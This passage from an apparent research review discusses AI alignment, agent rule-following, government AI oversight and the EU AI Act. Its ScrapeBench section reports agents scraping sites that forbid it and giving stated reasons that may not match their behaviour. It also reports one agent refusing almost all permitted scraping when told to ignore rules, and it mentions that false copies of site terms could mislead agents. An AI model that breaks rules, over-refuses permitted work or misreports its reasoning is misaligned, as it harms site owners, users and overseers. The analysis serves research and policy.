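Written values also depend on the designer anticipating what will happen. In their review's preprint, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) say that one of the main reasons for alignment research is that it is hard to foresee every situation an autonomous agent might meet. CAVA cannot take account of a feature that nobody included, whereas a learned system will at least respond to an unfamiliar situation, though it may respond badly.

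The calculations should be manageable for moderately sized problems. Ten options and 50 chains of influence would produce 500 arguments and about 250,000 possible attacks, which a computer can check quickly. Writing the contexts is harder, because they can conflict in the cases where people most need help with a decision. Suppose one context puts watering first for new seedlings and another puts saving water first in a drought. If there are seedlings during a drought, the two conflict, and CAVA cannot combine them because neither is a more specific version of the other.

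Written values therefore look most useful for narrow, repeated decisions where an organisation must be able to defend its priorities. They are a poor fit for a general-purpose assistant, because it is used in too many situations for anyone to describe in advance.

### Do AI agents follow the rules they read?

General-purpose agents have to interpret rules that other people wrote, often in ordinary prose. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tests whether such agents obey websites that forbid scraping, the automated collection of their content. Joseph Marvin Imperial, an ART-AI student from the 2022 intake, studies how to make generative AI follow written standards (AIhub, *Interview with Joseph Marvin Imperial*, 2025). Daniel Slate and Noam Kolt work at other universities, and outside funders supported the study.

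The researchers collected the rules of 1,895 popular websites from their terms of service, which are written in legal prose, and from robots.txt, a short file that lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. A language model labelled the rules, and its labels matched the researchers' own on about 98% of a sample. Scraping was prohibited in at least one of the two places by 1,626 sites, and the other 269 did not prohibit it. The researchers then told six AI agents to scrape each site's landing page. An agent broke the rules if it fetched any ordinary page from a site that prohibited scraping.

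When the instruction did not mention rules, five of the six agents almost never complied, and the sixth, Grok, complied 11% of the time. Other versions of the instruction linked to the rules, included their full text with a strong legal warning, or told the agent to ignore them.

| Agent | Complied when given links | Complied when given the text and a legal warning | Complied when told to ignore the rules |
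|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |

When told to ignore the rules, Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that prohibited scraping, but it also refused to scrape 98.5% of the sites that had no prohibition. It was therefore reacting to the wording of the request rather than to each site's rules.

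When given links to the rules, the agents usually checked them. GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time, yet it scraped 86% of the sites that prohibited scraping. When the researchers pasted the same rules into the instruction, without any warning, its compliance rose to 74%. It could evidently apply the rules in many cases where it had looked them up but not followed them.

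Imperial and colleagues mainly blame misinterpretation for the violations. They examined 1,260 violations, and the agents had given a reason for 535 of them. In about 70% of those 535, the agent found no restriction in robots.txt and disregarded the terms of service. In another 18.5%, the agent misread the terms as allowing scraping.

That cannot be the whole explanation. Robots.txt alone prohibited scraping on 602 of the 1,626 sites, so an agent that obeyed robots.txt and ignored every site's terms would have complied 37% of the time. Three of the four agents that almost always opened the file complied much less often. The labels may explain part of the gap. A site could count as prohibiting scraping if its robots.txt named a particular company's crawler, and another company's agent might reasonably conclude that the ban did not apply to it. The reasons agents give may also differ from the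 actual causes of their behaviour.

People were more cautious, but not much better at distinguishing sites that prohibited scraping from those that did not. The researchers asked 180 participants to decide whether to scrape a series of sites. With the plain instruction, they declined 49% of the time when a site prohibited scraping and 39% of the time when it did not. Those who read the terms complied more often than those who did not (67% compared with 56%), although people who read terms may already be more careful.

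Several of the tested models now have successors, which may do better. The study also covered only one kind of rule, robots.txt, and Kim and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary scraping programs respect it selectively too. Fetching a single public page is a minor breach, so the results don't show how agents would treat rules that are more serious to break.

The results show that developers can't assume an agent will follow a rule just because it has read it. Imperial and colleagues suggest that regulators could require AI companies to build legal instructions into their agents, since most users will not paste in a site's terms. But agents given the terms in their instructions mostly stopped checking the live site, so someone could mislead them with a false copy.

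Enforcing the rule outside the agent, with ordinary software that checks robots.txt and blocks the visit, would be more reliable. But 1,024 sites in this sample prohibited scraping only in their terms of service. To enforce those terms, the software would have to interpret legal prose, and it could make the same kinds of error as the agents.

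## How should governments use AI, regulate it and answer for it?

Governments write many of the rules for AI, and they also use it themselves, for example to detect fraud, assess risks in social care and predict crime. People who disagree with a public body's AI system usually can't switch to another provider, so they depend on someone being answerable for it.

### Describing AI in government

Researchers in computer science, law and public administration often describe AI systems in government in different terms. In *Artificial intelligence in government* (2022), Straub, Morgan and colleagues tried to measure this inconsistency and then fix it. Of the four authors, only Deborah Morgan, who joined ART-AI in 2020, was from the centre.

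They collected 99 influential articles, used software to extract up to ten keywords from each, and kept 69 terms that expressed a relevant idea, such as "transparency" or "risk". They then linked terms that appeared together. Of these terms, 64 had at least one link, but there were only 120 of the 2,016 possible links (about 6%), and none between "trust" and "public".

Straub and colleagues conclude that researchers in the different disciplines are not connecting their ideas. The method probably exaggerates the gap, because it kept so few terms from each article. "Transparency" appeared only five times, and "fairness" not at all, although both are common subjects in this field. But earlier reviews also found the field fragmented, so the general conclusion is plausible.

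Their solution is to describe every government AI system on three dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Operational fitness | How well the system works and meets technical standards | Basic, intermediate, advanced |
| Epistemic alignment | How far the people affected have the knowledge they need about the system | Nominal, dispersed, uniform |
| Normative divergence | How far its behaviour departs from official standards and from what those people find acceptable | Low, moderate, high |

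One of their examples is GOV.UK Related Links, which suggests other pages to people visiting the UK government's website. They rate it advanced (it works well), dispersed for knowledge (some people know much more about it than others) and low for divergence (its behaviour is broadly acceptable). They also rate complex autonomous weapons as advanced, but nominal for knowledge and high for divergence. The framework therefore separates whether a system works from whether a government should use it.

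The ratings are illustrations rather than measurements, and some rest only on the researchers' own judgement. The levels also need tighter definitions, because high divergence means in one place that a system consistently departs from official standards and in another that it follows them inconsistently. A benefits system that broke official rules in one case out of ten would have high divergence under the second definition but not the first.

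A more serious weakness is the assumption that governments withdraw systems that fail, so that every system still in use has at least basic fitness. Straub and colleagues cite a study in which about half of decisions to pause or cancel a system involved doubts about its effectiveness. That helps explain why governments withdraw systems, but it doesn't show that they withdraw all the bad ones. The British Post Office relied for years on Horizon, a faulty accounting system, while hundreds of its workers were wrongfully prosecuted over losses the software had reported.

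### Oversight by teams

Public bodies often promise to prevent such failures by keeping a person "in the loop" to check the system. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) argue in *'Team-in-the-loop'* that this poorly describes how public services check important decisions, because teams usually do the checking. Morgan wrote the paper with five researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, on a different subject from Morgan's thesis.

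Morgan and colleagues apply a framework from Elinor Ostrom to hospitals in England and Wales. The framework sorts an organisation's working rules, including the unwritten ones, into seven types. Ostrom's work also influenced the Bath research on software agents that revise their own rules.

| Type of rule | How it works in a hospital | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Authority and legal liability depend on a person's role | Data specialists have no clear place in the team |
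| Boundary | Doctors need training and a licence | Automation removes tasks that juniors learn from |
| Aggregation | Several specialists contribute, and one named consultant is responsible | The team may settle on the system's answer too early |
| Information | Seniors question juniors about their reasoning | Staff may defer to the output or have too much to read |
| Payoff | Doctors face sanctions for poor oversight and benefit from training juniors | They have less reason to put effort into supervising software |
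| Scope | National guidance limits the treatments on offer | A doctor who rejects the system's recommendation may worry about liability |
| Choice | A person's role and experience determine what they may decide | The system may add options or promote some over others |

When a junior doctor recommends a treatment, the consultant can ask what else the doctor considered and how certain they are. The answers can expose a mistake and help the consultant judge how closely to supervise that doctor next time. An AI system might supply only a score and some documentation. A language model can answer follow-up questions, but the reasons it gives may not be the real ones, as with the web-scraping agents.

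The point about training is probably the most important for policy. A hospital could automate routine work without immediate loss of quality, then find ten years later that its consultants have too little experience to notice when the system goes wrong. Checking the system's accuracy when buying it would not reveal this risk.

Morgan and colleagues drew mainly on published research rather than observing teams at work, and call for empirical studies. Junior staff in a team may be reluctant to contradict a senior colleague, so five reviewers do not necessarily provide five independent checks. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for oversight by reviewers who lack the time, expertise, evidence or authority to do the job. It recommends testing whether reviewers have these things, and a public body could apply the same test to a whole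 team.

### When a system discounts what people say

Even a well-run team might never hear from the person whose case it is deciding. Catriona Gray, who joined ART-AI in 2019 and now has a doctorate, examines this problem in *Testimonial Injustice in Governmental AI Systems* (2023). The title comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who used "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little credit. Gray looks at government systems that test or contest people's accounts of themselves, and finds three ways in which they can do this kind of harm:

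- **Obviation:** the system largely bypasses the person's account and relies on other data, such as records or measurements of the body.
- **Diminishment:** officials hear the account but give it less weight because they trust the computer more. Horizon is one of Gray's examples, since the accused workers in effect had to prove that no money was missing.
- **Impugnment:** the system judges whether the person is telling the truth. The EU-funded iBorderCtrl project, for example, tried to detect lies from the facial movements of people crossing borders.

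Gray's example of the first is an American tool that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. It used the answers to 137 questions, which defendants gave or officials took from criminal records. A defendant might say they often got into fights at school, but have no chance to add that they were defending a younger brother. They also wouldn't know what the answer would be used to predict. Gray argues that the defendant is then a source of information, but their account isn't taken seriously.

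Like the housing applicant whose form the council lost, the defendant would still need a way to present the missing fact to someone with the power to change the result, even after receiving an accurate explanation.

Gray also doesn't think training officials to be more open-minded would be enough. Responsibility is spread across software suppliers, managers and frontline staff, and incentives can discourage a fair hearing. Dutch officials who used a discriminatory system to flag suspected childcare benefit fraud, for example, were under pressure to recover more money than the scheme cost. Gray calls for stronger rights for the people affected and more democratic control over AI, but doesn't set out a specific procedure. A reasonable minimum would be a chance for those people to give their account, before the decision, to an official who can act on it.

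The chapter is a philosophical argument built on published cases, so it can't show how common these harms are. Some of the examples are also weak evidence about AI in everyday government, because Horizon was conventional accounting software and iBorderCtrl was a research project. One experiment Gray cites found that public servants did not generally defer to algorithms, though they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype. Diminishment may therefore be a bigger danger for groups that officials already distrust than for claimants in general.

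*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) extends the subject beyond government decisions to false statements by generative AI and the exclusion of poorer countries from AI governance.

### Are officials any fairer?

The best reply to Gray is that human officials are often inconsistent, and that a statistical system would at least treat identical cases alike. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one immigration judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Those applicants could all speak for themselves, but how much this helped them depended heavily on the judge. Gray accepts that asylum officials were discounting people's accounts long before they had AI.

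This is a good argument for using statistics to monitor officials, and perhaps for giving them a recommended decision, but a weaker one for removing the hearing. A system can compare cases only by the facts it records. If two people miss an appointment with a benefits office, one because they forgot and the other because they were in hospital, a system that records only the absence will treat them the same. It will also repeat the mistake in every similar case, while a harsh official affects only their own caseload.

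But a consistent system is easier to audit and correct, and Gray gives this advantage too little attention. A government could combine the two by using a standard assessment for every case, letting each person respond to it, and recording how often officials change the result and for whom.

### Who decides to adopt the system?

A public body chooses and buys an AI system before anyone can contest a decision made with it. In *Why I study the adoption of AI*, Gray argues that accountability should also cover this earlier stage, and proposes studying it through interviews, observation and archives. This would usefully supplement audits of finished systems, which may reveal a high error rate without explaining why the organisation wanted the software or who rejected the alternatives.

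Gray's thesis, *Knowledge, value and risk in AI governance*, has a similar scope. According to ART-AI's profile of Catriona Gray, Gray planned the thesis as a series of publications on how institutions adopt and regulate AI that depends on data. The chapter on testimony fits this plan and acknowledges the UKRI grant that funded the centre.

Gray's *AI governance under the second Trump administration* (2026) also examines power, in this case in American workplaces. It warns that further Supreme Court rulings could weaken organised labour, but also finds that workers increasingly treat AI adoption as something to fight over collectively. The version published by E-AIPOWW, a project on AI policy and work, opens with the administration's dismissal of hundreds of thousands of federal employees. Cuts on that scale could also affect the public by leaving agencies with fewer people to hear appeals.

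### What EU law requires now

Several Bath papers on regulation concern the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. The Act covers British companies that sell AI systems in the EU, but not British public bodies' use of AI in the UK. Its main provisions take effect at different times.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original Article 5 bans, including harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
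| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as decisions on public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2028 |

An EU amendment in force since 27 July postponed the two dates for high-risk systems and added the nudification ban, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

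The delay matters for both team oversight and testimony. The high-risk rules require organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and require at least two people to confirm a match for some uses of biometric identification. This comes close to what Morgan and colleagues want, although the rules give little guidance on how a team should work together.

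The Act already bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's sexual orientation, which is one of the practices Gray criticises. It classes lie detectors at borders as high-risk rather than banning them, so the relevant duties will not apply until December 2027.

The Commission's new powers won't fill this gap, because they apply to companies that supply general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and don't give a benefit claimant a new way to challenge an agency's decision. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026), the Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

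### When does persuasion become manipulation?

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some manipulative AI, but manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. In *Regulating AI* (2024), which is on ART-AI's publication list, Elsa Zhong, Eamonn O'Neill and Janina Hoffmann use behavioural economics and psychology to interpret the ban. Writing before the EU adopted the Act, they argued that the draft left key terms too vague to apply. They defined subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, and described three subliminal and five manipulative ones with examples of how AI might use them. They also thought the draft gave people too little protection and proposed changes to its wording.

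The final version of the main ban on manipulation has four parts:

1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

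In an invented example, a lender's chatbot says "Many customers choose €10,000" before asking how much someone wants to borrow. Psychologists call the influence of a first number "anchoring". The lender uses this opening because it knows that it leads people to borrow more. To measure the effect, a regulator has the lender remove the sentence for half of 2,000 customers, chosen at random. Of the 1,000 who see it, 300 take a loan they can't afford, compared with 180 of the others.

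Behavioural research helps with the first part of the test by identifying a known technique. The experiment is good evidence for the third part because the sentence led to about 120 extra unaffordable loans, although no one can tell which customers would have borrowed less without it. Serious debt could satisfy the fourth part.

The second part is harder because the customers could still read the interest rate and refuse the loan. The lender would argue that the sentence influenced their decision without appreciably impairing their ability to make it. Psychologists can measure how strong the influence was, but a regulator or court must decide how much influence is too much. The first part could also be difficult if the chatbot had discovered the tactic by trial and error, because the lender might deny that anyone had used it purposefully.

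The nudification ban covers a particular product instead of a general kind of influence. The Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that the ban had taken effect. A specific ban is easier to enforce, but it can't cover a harmful technique that nobody has thought of yet. The general test can cover new techniques if regulators can gather evidence like that from the lending experiment.

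### Testing AI with a regulator

A regulatory sandbox is one way to gather evidence before a product reaches the public. The regulator selects the firms and agrees a test plan with each, usually with a time limit. Under the AI Act, a firm that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines for breaches during the test, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. After the test, the firm receives a report it can use to help show that the product complies with the law.

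Morgan's thesis project compares sandbox schemes as "anticipatory" regulation, which tries to deal with problems before they become widespread. Morgan outlined the work in a two-page conference paper, *Anticipatory regulatory instruments for AI systems* (2023), which is too short to report the full comparison and so is not a basis for ranking the schemes. Morgan is not among the graduates that ART-AI has announced, so it is unclear whether Bath has awarded the degree.

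Any comparison depends on what counts as success. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the UK Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox. This clearly benefited the firms, but it doesn't show that their customers were any safer.

Sandboxes also risk regulatory capture, in which a regulator starts to put an industry's interests ahead of the public's. Staff who spend months helping a company improve its product may become reluctant to reject it, and they may learn about the technology mainly from the company. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing its reasons for admitting firms, reporting failed tests as well as successful ones, and having different staff make later enforcement decisions. But if the two groups of staff were completely separate, the enforcement staff would miss some of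 what was learned in the sandbox.

The Act as adopted in 2024 gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one AI sandbox running. The July 2026 amendment changed parts of the Act's timetable, so a firm that wants to apply should check the current deadline with its national authority.

### Can developers assess themselves?

Sandboxes can take only a limited number of firms, and most developers will have to check their own systems. In 2020 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), a voluntary questionnaire. It covers seven areas:

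- human oversight
- safety
- privacy
- transparency
- fairness
- the effects on society and the environment
- accountability

In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2023), Charles Radclyffe, Mafalda Ribeiro and Robert Wortham reviewed the list and considered whether companies would find it useful and adopt it. They recommended that bodies like the expert group do more to turn broad principles into practical help for the people who build and sell AI. They also suggested learning from how companies already report on their environmental and social effects and their governance. Ribeiro was an ART-AI student, but the review was separate from her doctoral thesis, which was on nerve stimulation.

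That comparison is useful partly as a warning, because a company can publish a long report on its environmental record without changing much. Self-assessment has the same weakness, since the organisation answering the questions benefits from a good result. It can still help a conscientious developer find problems early, but an outsider can't tell a careful assessment from a careless one without seeing the evidence behind the answers.

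ART-AI says its advisers, partners and staff connect it to the expert group. These connections may have helped the recommendations reach policymakers, but they are not evidence that anyone adopted them.

Self-assessment will remain important after the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including decisions on public benefits, providers will check their own systems for compliance, without an outside assessor. Unlike ALTAI, this check will be compulsory, and providers will have to keep technical documents that the authorities can inspect.
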